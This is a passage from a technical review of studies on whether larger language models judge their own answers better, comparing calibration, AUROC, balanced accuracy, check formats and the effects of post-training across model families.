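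A strict checker may also reject every answer to a question, leaving nothing to average. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives such a question the accuracy it had before checking, so the gain is zero. This is sensible for a user who must give some answer, but it means a checker isn't penalized for rejecting all the answers to a hard question, including the right ones.

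Finally, the edge also depends on the mistakes a model makes. If a larger model's mistakes are harder to spot, it has to judge better just to keep the same edge. Qwen-2's judging may therefore have improved even though its edge stayed flat, and only an experiment that varies the checker and the answers separately can show whether it did.

### The same problem with stated confidence

Calibration error can fall with size for much the same reason. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 on both ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher, and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly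 changed with size.

The table gives the ARC-Challenge results for two families. For comparison, it includes the calibration error of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy and always states a confidence of 0.9.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if confidence were always 0.9 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.56 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.24 | 0.492 |
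| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.15 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.02 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.02 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.65 | 0.516 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.17 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.01 | 0.509 |

From Gemma 3 1B to 12B, calibration error falls by a factor of ten while AUROC stays at about chance. The 12B model looks well calibrated, but its stated confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong. In Qwen2.5, AUROC improves from 0.52 to 0.66, so the model does get better at judging its answers, though far less than the fall in calibration error suggests. Gemma 3 also improves on TruthfulQA, from 0.49 to 0.64.

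### Larger checkers do better on the same answers

When every checker judges the same answers, the accuracy of those answers can't distort the comparison. Song and colleagues made this comparison within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, using both one-word verdicts and reasoned scores, and found that the absolute gap increased with larger checkers. The mix of right and wrong answers, the room for improvement and the subtlety of the mistakes were the same for each checker, so the larger ones must have been better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

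Song and colleagues found that the gap shrank when they kept the checker fixed and used answers from a larger model. They attribute this to mistakes that are harder to detect. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the drop for Llama-2, although it can shrink the gap by leaving less room for improvement. With t and f fixed, the formula predicts a larger gap for the 70B model's answers than for the 7B model's, unless the checker accepts right answers about eight times as often as wrong ones. When the 70B model checked its own answers, it accepted right ones only an estimated 1.15 to 1.3 times as often as wrong ones. Since the gap fell instead of rising, the larger models' answers were probably harder to judge.

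Kadavath and colleagues had found both effects two years earlier with a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy in this way. They took answers from models of each size, had models of the other sizes give a P(True) for them, and computed AUROC for each pairing. Larger models were better checkers. Smaller models' answers were easier for every model to judge, including models that hadn't written them, so the difficulty of judging one's own answers can't be the full explanation.

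Compute rises in proportion to model size in this series, so these results are some of the clearest evidence that judging improves with scale, though four models are too few to establish the shape of the trend.

### Why stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They had 15 instruction-tuned models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answer questions and then check answers from all 15, including their own. The questions were 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. Each model wrote out its reasoning before judging an answer correct or incorrect.

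Verifiers accepted wrong answers much more often when they came from stronger models. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B (its false positive rate) but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its edge would have been only 0.2, whereas accepting 70% of the right answers from Llama-3.1-8B would have given it an edge of 1.2.

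A stronger model gets the easy questions right, so its wrong answers come mostly from hard ones, and that alone might make them harder to reject. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by measuring rejection rates only on problems that every model got wrong at least once. They drew one wrong answer per problem from each model and repeated the draw eight times. Because every model was compared on the same problems, the difference comes from the answers themselves.

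To find out what had changed, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for obvious defects in 98,782 wrong answers, such as contradictions, arithmetic errors or a missing final answer. Stronger models' wrong answers had fewer of these defects. Strong models typically went wrong by overlooking a case early on and then reasoning consistently to the wrong result. The checker can follow every step of such a solution without finding an error.

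The opposite error, rejecting a right answer, depended mainly on the question. Zhou and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Checkers accepted more right answers as questions became easier, but how often they rejected wrong ones showed no clear trend with difficulty. Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, so on hard questions they could reject a right answer because their own was wrong. In the hard group, GPT-4o's reasoning contained such a mistake in 39% of its wrongful rejections.

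This affects how t and f change as a model grows and checks its own answers. The model should accept more of its right answers (t), because the questions are easier for it, but also more of its wrong answers (f). Both rates therefore change, although the worked example held them fixed. The rise in f lowers the relative gap, while higher accuracy raises it.

### A stronger checker helps most on questions of middling difficulty

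Zhou and colleagues scored checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Averaged over all the questions, models that solved more problems were also better checkers, and the relationship was close to a straight line. The relationship looked different when they separated the questions by difficulty.

- On maths problems that 20% to 30% of attempts solved, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.
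- On maths problems that 40% to 50% of attempts solved, better solvers were steadily better checkers. The correlation was above 0.9.
- On the easiest maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1.

The easy problems show that a model can be able to solve a question and still miss a subtle mistake in someone else's solution. On hard reasoning questions, some checkers did worse than chance, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the small number of answer options. Suppose a checker always picks a wrong option out of three and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25.

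The choice of test questions can make the benefit of scale look large or small. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as filters for maths answers. GPT-4o's advantage narrowed on very easy questions, very hard questions, and answers from strong models, where neither checker helped much. With GPT-4o as the checker, weak to mid-strength models gained the most. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B trailed Gemma 2 27B by 10.3 points before filtering with this same checker and by 2.5 points after.

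These results concern problem-solving ability, which is not the same as compute or size. Only about one in fifteen of the answers each model checked was its own, so the averages are weak evidence of whether models favour their own answers.

### Which measures isolate judging

We first need a measure of judging that doesn't change merely because a model gets more answers right. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, t − f, or the equivalent balanced accuracy, (1 + t − f)/2. In their example, 83 of 1,000 outputs break a rule. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs, while another catches 57% and clears 92%. The second judge gives more correct verdicts overall, 90% against 85%, only because harmless outputs are so common. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81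 against 0.75.

Applying several measures to the unchanging checker from the worked example shows which of them pass this test.

| Measure (t = 0.9, f = 0.6) | 10% accuracy | 50% accuracy | 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 45% | 65% | 80% |
| Relative gap | 4.8% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 6.4% | 9.1% | 9.0% |
| t − f | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
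| Balanced accuracy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The share of uncertainty removed, a measure from information theory, is the information that a confidence score carries about correctness divided by the total uncertainty about correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, prefers it because AUROC makes no adjustment for how often a model is right. But in the table, the share of uncertainty removed still varies somewhat with accuracy when the checker stays the same, so it is less suitable for comparing models of different strength.

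Cacioli applied it to the probabilities that four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave to their own answers. On TriviaQA, the most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the least informative probabilities (AUROC 0.76), and the least accurate, the Llama 3 base model, had the most informative (0.85). High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee good discrimination, although these models are too close in size to show much about the effect of scale. Grading errors can also distort any measure of judging. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking between accuracy and informativeness, but that result disappeared when Cacioli found that the automatic grader had marked many correct but wordy answers as wrong, lowering one model's accuracy by 13 points.

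The edge t/f − 1 also stays constant in the example, but it does not reflect how many right answers the checker rejects. A checker that accepts 9% of right answers and 6% of wrong ones has the same edge, and so the same gap in accuracy, as one that accepts 90% and 60%. But the first checker's t − f is only 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the second. That may not matter to someone who can easily sample more answers, but the first checker is a much poorer judge of any single answer.

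Psychologists sometimes make a stronger adjustment. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that ability at a task limits the information available for judging one's own answers, so discrimination should improve with ability even without special skill at self-assessment. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual correction, the M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′. Here d′ is the actual ability at the task, and meta-d′ is the ability that would be needed to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the information that went into the answer.

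That ratio measures only whether a model judges itself better than its ability would predict. It also requires a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli dropped it for open-ended questions because it stays close to 1 there by construction. If the question is whether larger models catch more of their mistakes, improvement that comes from knowing more still counts.

Balanced accuracy and AUROC remove the direct effect of a model's accuracy, but both still fall when its mistakes become subtler. When checkers give scores, AUROC is the better of the two, because balanced accuracy also depends on where each model sets its cut-off. Only having the models judge the same answers also removes the effect of subtler mistakes. The cross-evaluation by Kadavath and colleagues removes both effects, and it found that larger models were better judges.

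## How does the form of the check change the trend with size?

Larger models generally check themselves better with every form of check, but the improvement is steadier with some forms than with others. Song and colleagues compared four formats and found the most consistent trend when the model wrote a few words of reasoning before its verdict. A single-token check or a tournament between answers sometimes helped one model but harmed a larger one in the same family.

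### Four ways to ask for a check

The table shortens the prompts.

| Format | Prompt | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Is this solution correct or incorrect? Reply with one word. | Those with the highest probability of "Correct" |
| Reasoned yes or no | Explain your verdict in at most 50 words, then write "correct" or "incorrect". | Those judged correct |
| Reasoned score | Explain your score in at most 50 words, then give a number from 1 to 10. | Those at or above a cut-off |
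| Tournament | Here are solutions A and B. Explain your choice in at most 50 words, then name the better one. | The winners |

In the single-token check, the model writes no reasoning. Software reads the probabilities of the two possible next words and computes

score = P(Correct) / (P(Correct) + P(Incorrect)).

This score is almost the same as P(True). It is continuous, so it can rank 128 answers to a question even if the model would label all of them correct. In their main comparison, Song and colleagues kept the top-scoring fifth of the answers to each question.

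In the tournament, the model compares answers in pairs and only the winners go on to the next round, so five rounds leave one answer in 32. Suppose a share a of the answers is right, and the model picks the right answer with probability q when a pair contains one right and one wrong. After one round, the share of right answers is

a² + 2a(1 − a)q = a + a(1 − a)(2q − 1).

With a = 50% and q = 60%, one round raises accuracy to 55% and five rounds raise it to 74%. A slight preference for wrong answers also compounds, so with q = 40%, five rounds would lower accuracy to 26%. These figures assume that q stays constant, which is optimistic. Song and colleagues found that the gain per round generally shrank, because the wrong answers that remain are the ones the model tends to prefer.

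### The same models under different checks

The next table shows the Qwen-1.5 results on GSM8K. Each cell gives the published relative gap, then the absolute gap in percentage points.

| Model | Single token, top fifth | Reasoned yes or no | Tournament, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | −1.60%, −1.42 | −0.03%, −0.02 | 0.59%, 0.44 |
| 1.8B | 4.01%, 2.70 | 4.45%, 1.58 | −0.39%, −0.44 |
| 4B | 9.31%, 4.63 | 8.22%, 2.36 | 5.24%, 2.08 |
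| 7B | 15.84%, 7.42 | 14.06%, 4.07 | 10.26%, 3.59 |
| 14B | −15.54%, −5.61 | 7.77%, 1.79 | 12.19%, 3.16 |
| 32B | −6.67%, −1.98 | 15.31%, 3.07 | −4.55%, −1.03 |
| 72B | 18.65%, 4.75 | 21.82%, 3.55 | 32.06%, 6.40 |

The single-token check seems to improve with scale up to 7B, but it makes the answers worse at 14B and works again at 72B. The gain from the reasoned yes-or-no check also dips at 14B but stays positive from 1.8B up.

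The relative gaps for the single-token check seem to come from a different calculation, as noted earlier, so the absolute gaps are safer for comparing formats. At 72B, the reasoned yes-or-no check has the higher relative gap, but the single-token check raised accuracy more (4.75 points against 3.55).

One reason is that the formats discard very different shares of the answers. Keeping the top fifth always removes 80% of them, and the tournament removes 97%. A yes-or-no check removes only what the model rejects, so it has little effect when the model approves nearly everything. A strict filter has a larger effect, which is helpful if the model ranks answers well and harmful if it ranks them badly.

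The six model families tested on GSM8K give 15 comparisons between a model and the next larger one. The relative gap rose in 14 of them with the reasoned yes or no, 14 with the reasoned score (cut-off 8), 13 with the single token and only 10 with the tournament. The single token is nearly as consistent as reasoning by this count, but it had one large fall, of 31 percentage points, from Qwen-1.5 7B to 14B. With the tournament, the relative gap failed to rise in more families. It fell from 15.0% at 8B to −1.0% at 70B in Llama-3.1, and from 24.8% at 9B to 8.9% at 34B in Yi-1.5.

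### Why a single token is less stable

The failure at 14B comes from the very top of the ranking. Without a check, the model's answers are right 63.9% of the time. The top-scoring 20% are right 58.3% of the time and the top-scoring 30% are right 61.8% of the time, so the answers between those two limits must be right

(0.3 × 61.8 − 0.2 × 58.3) / 0.1 ≈ 69%

of the time. The answers just below the top fifth were therefore much better than the top fifth itself. The 32B model has the same problem, with about 74% just below the top fifth and 68% in it. The score does contain some information about correctness in these models, but something else pushes certain wrong answers to the top. Song and colleagues don't identify what it is.

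The choice of a fixed cut-off can also change the trend with size. If the filter keeps every answer with a single-token score above 0.7, the relative gaps for Qwen-2 are 5.2%, 9.8%, 16.5% and 4.9% from 0.5B to 72B. With a cut-off of 0.8 they are −8.9%, 2.6%, 9.2% and 11.6%, so the 72B model goes from worst to best. Song and colleagues found that the best cut-off for a given format was the same for most models. They suggested finding it on a small model and reusing it on a large one to save computation, but warned that it may not carry over to other tasks.

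A single-token check also leaves no room for intermediate steps. With 50 words, a model can redo a multiplication before giving a verdict. Without such steps, a check can be very weak. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated its own final answers to 300 GSM8K problems, using fewer than eight tokens per check on average. The ratings had almost no correlation with correctness (0.02), and using them to decide which answers to keep was no better than choosing at random.

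However, Kadavath and colleagues' single-token results improved quite regularly with size. Their measure may explain part of the difference, because a model can also raise its AUROC by recognising hard questions, which doesn't help when the measure keeps the top fifth of the answers to each question.

On individual questions, the single-token check tended to push accuracy to an extreme, while reasoned checks slightly improved accuracy on most questions. When Song and colleagues trained the 7B model on answers filtered by single-token scores, the gap fell to nearly zero after one round. Lu and colleagues say they used reasoned checks throughout because reasoning is more stable.

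### Requiring two formats to agree

Scores from different check formats correlate only weakly, even when the same model checks the same answers. Correlations are generally highest between variants of one format, such as two single-token filters or two reasoned checks. In larger models, the questions that benefit from checking are more often the same across formats.

Weak correlation between checks means one may catch mistakes that another misses. Suppose two checks each accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and err independently. Both will accept 81% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, then 60% of the answers accepted by one check are right, compared with 69% of those accepted by both.

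The measured gains are smaller. For Qwen-2 7B, the reasoned yes or no adds 2.4 points and the reasoned score adds 2.0. Requiring both adds 3.4, less than the sum of the two, so the checks overlap. Requiring both worked better than either alone in 19 of the 21 models. The exceptions were Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has almost no ability to check, and Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the benefit may come simply from asking twice, because each reasoned verdict is one random sample.

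Combining the reasoned checks doesn't make the trend with size more regular. Divided by the room for improvement, the combined gap rises at every step except from Qwen-1.5 7B to 14B, just as it does with the reasoned yes or no alone. Adding the single-token filter can lower accuracy. With all three formats, the 14B model loses 5.6 points, because the single-token filter selects wrong answers and the reasoned checks don't make up for it.

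### Options, examples and other answers

Kadavath and colleagues found that format had a large effect even among checks that ask for a single token. In the default BIG Bench format, a model has to write out its chosen option in full. Calibration improved when the researchers labelled the options (A), (B) and (C) and asked only for a letter, and it improved again when they added five worked examples.

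Replacing the last option with "none of the above" undid much of this. On MMLU, accuracy fell sharply, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option (D) too rarely, even after seeing twenty examples. The change makes some questions ambiguous, but the researchers judged that most MMLU questions still made sense. To choose "none of the above", a model has to reject every concrete option, which is more like rejecting its own answer than picking the best of several options is. The good calibration of large models on lettered options is therefore weak evidence that they can check their own answers.

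Worked examples improved the calibration of P(True) more than its AUROC. Without examples from the same task, the 52B model noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones, but it gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 0.5. On GSM8K and HumanEval, a fixed prompt with six short, unrelated examples seemed to work better than twenty examples from the task, possibly because answers to these tasks are long.

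Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped more with short answers than with long ones. If the list for "Who was the third president of the United States?" contains Thomas Jefferson twice and three other names once each, the repetition is a useful clue. But two correct programs may share almost no lines, so the model would have to work out what each one does to see that they agree.

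### Stated numbers and comparisons in newer models

Recent studies confirm that the same model can look like a good or a poor judge of its answers depending on the format of the check. On ARC-Challenge, Phalod found that the AUROC of P(True) rose from 0.77 for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.89 for the 7B model, while Shen found that the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.49 to 0.58.

The contrast exaggerates the effect of the check, because the models also answered in different ways. The 7B model got 60% right in Phalod's test, where software picked the option for it, and 88% in Shen's, where it named a letter itself. Many of the mistakes in Phalod's test must therefore have been on questions the model could answer in another format, and such mistakes are easier to catch.

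*Not One Belief* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring several confidence measures on the same transcript. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, while P(True) and the probability of the answer both had AUROCs near 0.85. After a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.73 and that of answer probability fell to 0.63, so a ranking of measures from one kind of conversation may not hold in another.

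*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) varied both format and size, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Before the study's own training, accuracy rose from 27% to 44% with size, but the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.69 to 0.64. Averaging over the digits a model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, gave a higher AUROC at all three sizes than using only the number it wrote, so writing a single number loses some information about correctness.

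*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found no consistent relation between size and calibration in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The two smaller models' stated confidence averaged about 99%, while the largest model was somewhat underconfident. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that asking for a numerical confidence alongside the answer changed the probabilities of the answer's tokens and made them better at separating right answers from wrong ones, including in the larger models tested.

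Recent models have compared answers more successfully than the uneven tournament results from 2024 would suggest. *V1* (2026) found that a model's accuracy improved faster when it compared its solutions in pairs than when it rated them one at a time. It argues that deciding which of two solutions is better is more robust than giving either an absolute score. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a majority vote of several verifiers chose the right solution in 87.9% of pairs with one right and one wrong. By the formula above, that reliability would raise accuracy from 50% to 95% in three rounds, if it stayed the same for the solutions that remained after each round. Neither result establishes a trend with size.

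### Asking about effort instead of confidence

Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, asked 12 models to give seven ratings from 1 to 10 for each answer: confidence, the effort the task took, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and how relevant the task was to their goals. The questions came from 38 tasks, including coding, science and translation.

Effort and ability usually predicted mistakes better than confidence did. Using the best of the seven ratings instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the best of seven ratings would often beat confidence by chance alone. But effort was most often the best predictor overall, and did especially well on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Confidence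 and ability were more often the best predictors on factual recall, where a wrong answer takes no more effort than a right one.

Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, whereas their confidence was less strongly and consistently related to size. Estimates of success derived from the effort ratings stayed closer to actual accuracy across model sizes than confidence did, particularly on hard tasks. This result concerns calibration, and a rating can track a model's average success without being better at identifying its individual mistakes.

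The ratings kept most of their predictive value after Bhattacharyya and colleagues controlled for text length and an outside estimate of difficulty, but the researchers remain cautious about whether this is real self-monitoring. In a practical test, models could decline hard questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 39% of the questions it attempted when it first considered how much effort they would need, 35% when it considered its confidence instead, and 28% when it had to answer everything. Gemini 3.0 Flash rarely declined, and its accuracy barely changed.

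### An existing judgement, or a second attempt?

A better format may reveal a judgement the model has already formed. Alternatively, a model that reasons during the check may be attempting the problem again and accepting any answer that matches its new answer.

There is good evidence that models often check an answer by solving the problem again. In *S2R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 100 checks from each of four models and found that 26 to 37 avoided re-solving. When they told the models not to re-solve, the number rose to 44 to 61. They then trained three smaller models to check either with or without re-solving, and measured how the models judged their own first answers to MATH problems.

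| Model and method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, re-solving | 87.3% | 33.0% | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not re-solving | 77.3% | 21.8% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2 7B, re-solving | 90.2% | 32.6% | 0.58 |
| Qwen2 7B, not re-solving | 76.2% | 30.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, re-solving | 91.2% | 43.3% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, not re-solving | 82.8% | 32.0% | 0.51 |

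When models re-solved the problem, they accepted more right answers but also more wrong ones, so neither method was clearly better. Ma and colleagues suspect that a model's earlier solution influences its second attempt, which would lead the model to repeat its mistake.

If a model checks an answer by solving the problem again, its checking must improve as its answering improves. Suppose it accepts an answer only when a fresh attempt gives the same result, and two wrong attempts agree one time in five. At 30% accuracy, it accepts 30% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. At 60% accuracy, it accepts 60% and 8%. The difference between the two rates rises from 0.16 to 0.52, although the model has only become better at solving problems. Balanced accuracy can't rule out this explanation for better checking, because the model does judge answers more accurately.

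Training results also suggest that solving and verifying are overlapping skills. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training models only to verify their answers improved their problem-solving about as much as training them to solve problems. Presumably, a model rewarded for correct verdicts can get that reward by learning to solve the problems.

But re-solving can't explain everything. A single-token check leaves a model little room to solve a multi-step word problem, yet it raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 7B by 7.4 points, more than any format with written reasoning did. In the cross-evaluation by Kadavath and colleagues, which also used single-token verdicts, larger models judged the same answers better. On trivia, a model might recall the right answer in that one step, which would amount to re-solving the question. On long solutions, it seems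 more likely that larger models recognise signs of a mistake as they process the text.

Asking for written reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will check anything. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave models a seven-step procedure for checking claims in short reports, such as a satisfaction survey that 0.3% of users had answered. Models from 3B to 32B produced the sections the procedure called for in all 60 responses, but carried out a diagnostic check in only one, the same number as without the procedure. The 0.5B model didn't produce the sections. The study covers only three reports, none written by the models, but it shows that larger models can follow the format of a check without carrying it out.

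If a model makes the same mistake every time it solves a problem, repeating the check won't help much. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had models rank 128 of their own answers and split the ranking error into random variation and consistent bias. More checking reduced the random variation, but the bias levelled off, and the paper estimates that bias would make up 91% to 99% of the error as checking compute grows. Judging answers together gave less bias than scoring them one at a time. Some bias remained even in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is much more capable than GPT-OSS-20B, the model used in the main comparison.

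## Does the trend survive instruction tuning and reasoning training?

After post-training, larger models still tend to judge answers better, but they often gain no more than smaller models from checking their own. Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns, the mistakes it makes and how much checking it does before answering. It can also teach checking directly. In one experiment, this made a small model a better checker than a model twice its size without that training.

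### Overconfidence after post-training

Kadavath and colleagues gave an first warning after a quick experiment, in which models they had trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless were very poorly calibrated. They weren't surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86. It doesn't change which answers get the higher P(True), so the overconfidence alone didn't show that the models had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't correct.

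*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six newer models. Each model gave a P(True) for all four options of every MMLU question, so a quarter of the answers it judged were correct, regardless of its own accuracy. The table gives the calibration error of these scores. The last column shows how much higher the post-trained model's average P(True) was when the chat format presented an answer as the model's own instead of the user's.

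| Model | Error, base | Error, post-trained | Extra confidence in own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.233 | 13 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.113 | 11 points |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.214 | 16 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.194 | 7 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.655 | 31 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.318 | 16 points |

Post-training increased the error in all six models, but in each family the larger post-trained model still did better than the smaller one. Higher accuracy can't explain this because the share of right answers never changed, though it could explain Shen's results on stated confidence. The improvement is modest in Qwen3, and in Gemma 3 it is measured against a 4B model that did very badly. That model's error was 0.655 when a quarter of the answers were right, so it must have given a high P(True) to nearly every option.

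The chat format labels who wrote each turn, so a post-trained model can distinguish its own text from the user's. Under P(True), the models' extra confidence in their own answers shrank with size in all three families. When the models stated a percentage instead, this extra confidence grew with size, from 20 to 35 points in Qwen3 and from 12 to 32 in Gemma 3. As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence.

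*BaseCal* (2026) found the same loss of calibration in three model families on questions without answer options. In one family, Olmo 2, every post-training method it examined worsened calibration. Rescaling still works on recent models. In *BAS* (2026), adjusting the stated confidence of five models to fit a set of graded answers cut their calibration error on short factual questions from 60–90% to a few per cent.

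### Chat models without a clear trend

Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains from checking itself, which calibration error doesn't show. They repeated their experiment on the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and Llama-2 with GSM8K, and on Qwen-2.5-Instruct with MATH. Neither Qwen family showed the trend. In Qwen-1.5-Chat, even the accuracy of the answers didn't rise steadily with size, so the irregularity isn't specific to checking. Llama-2-Chat did show the trend, but it has only three models, and three results in random order would rise with size one time in six.

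Song and colleagues had thought this might happen. Post-training for some models, such as Llama 3.1, already includes a round of self-improvement, so a further check may add less.

### Checking its own answers, a relative's and a stranger's

Lu and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 37 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 21 post-trained models came from Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and a DeepSeek family of Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The other 16 were base versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Six of the nine benchmarks tested mathematics (GSM8K and the AIME competition), science, social science and common sense. The other three were artificial tasks (3-SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication).

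Each model solved the problems and checked proposed answers, writing out its reasoning before judging each one correct or incorrect. The answers came from the model itself, another model in its family or a model in a different family. The main measure was verifier gain, the checker's precision minus the accuracy of the solver (the model that wrote the answers). To test how well verifier gain predicts real improvements, the researchers had solvers retry until a checker accepted an answer. Across 144 solver-checker pairs, the real gains followed the predicted ones more closely with up to ten attempts than with up to three. Verifier gain can still overstate the improvement, because precision also rises when a checker rejects answers to questions that the solver can never get right.

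Larger post-trained models gave more correct verdicts and rejected fewer right answers. Their acceptance of wrong answers changed less regularly with size and often increased. The next table shows how these results changed as the checkers got better at solving the problems themselves.

| Whose answers | Wrong answers accepted by better solvers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's own | More | Smallest, and no higher for better solvers |
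| Same family | More | Slightly higher |
| Other families | Slightly fewer | Highest |

For Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the gain from self-checking was minimal. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gained more.

Lu and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards solutions that resemble their own. Part of the pattern can be explained more simply by which answers are being checked. When a strong model checks itself, few of the answers are wrong, and those few are hard to spot. When it checks answers from other families, many come from weak models. To use invented numbers, suppose it accepts 90% of right answers in both cases. If 80% of its own answers are right and it accepts 60% of the wrong ones, the accepted answers are 6 points more accurate than the full set. If 50% of a weaker model's answers are right and it accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the gain is 25 points. Zhou and colleagues did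 find that checkers accept wrong answers more often when a stronger model wrote them.

The researchers also measured how similar different models' solutions were. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and between families, the gain was smaller when solutions were more similar. But two strong models may well write more similar solutions than a strong one and a weak one, so the effect of similarity could partly be an effect of strength. A checker that solves the problem again and makes the same mistake will accept the wrong answer, however it is written. To test for favouritism, one could have several equally strong models judge the same wrong answers, all written by one of them.

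### Before and after reasoning training

Lu and colleagues also compared post-trained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with their base versions. Post-training raised average accuracy by 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families, post-trained models rejected fewer of their own right answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-checking fell. The gain from checking other families' answers rose, especially in Qwen3.

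The results on other families' answers are better evidence of judging ability, because the base and post-trained checkers judged largely the same answers. They suggest that post-training improved judging, and that the gain from self-checking fell because the models' own answers had also changed. More of those answers were right, and the remaining mistakes were probably harder to find. But some of the improvement in judging may only be familiarity with the format, because the prompts gave instructions without worked examples, and base models often handle instructions badly.

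Longer reasoning can also make some models more likely to accept answers, including wrong ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tested models on right and wrong factual claims at two levels of reasoning effort. At the higher effort, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted 90% of right claims, up from 82%, but rejected only 61% of wrong ones, down from 64%. It still judged claims slightly better overall, since its true positive rate minus its false positive rate rose from 0.46 to 0.51. The two smaller versions rejected fewer than half of the wrong claims at the higher effort. Google's Gemini 3 changed little at the two larger sizes, and its smallest version accepted fewer right claims.

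### Do reasoning models already check while they solve?

Lu and colleagues suggest a second explanation for the small gains, which is that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check adds little. They searched the models' outputs for phrases that signal checking and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

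If a model already corrects its mistakes while working, a small gain from a separate check need not mean poor judgement. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 first drafts right and can each spot 30 of the 40 mistakes. The first model gives its drafts as answers. A separate check removes 30 wrong ones and leaves 60 right answers out of 70, which raises accuracy from 60% to 86%, a gain of 26 points. The second model corrects the same 30 mistakes while working, so 90 of its answers are right. In a separate check, it accepts all 100 answers, including the ten wrong ones. Its gain is zero and its false positive rate is 100%, although it judges as well as the first model and ends up with more right answers.

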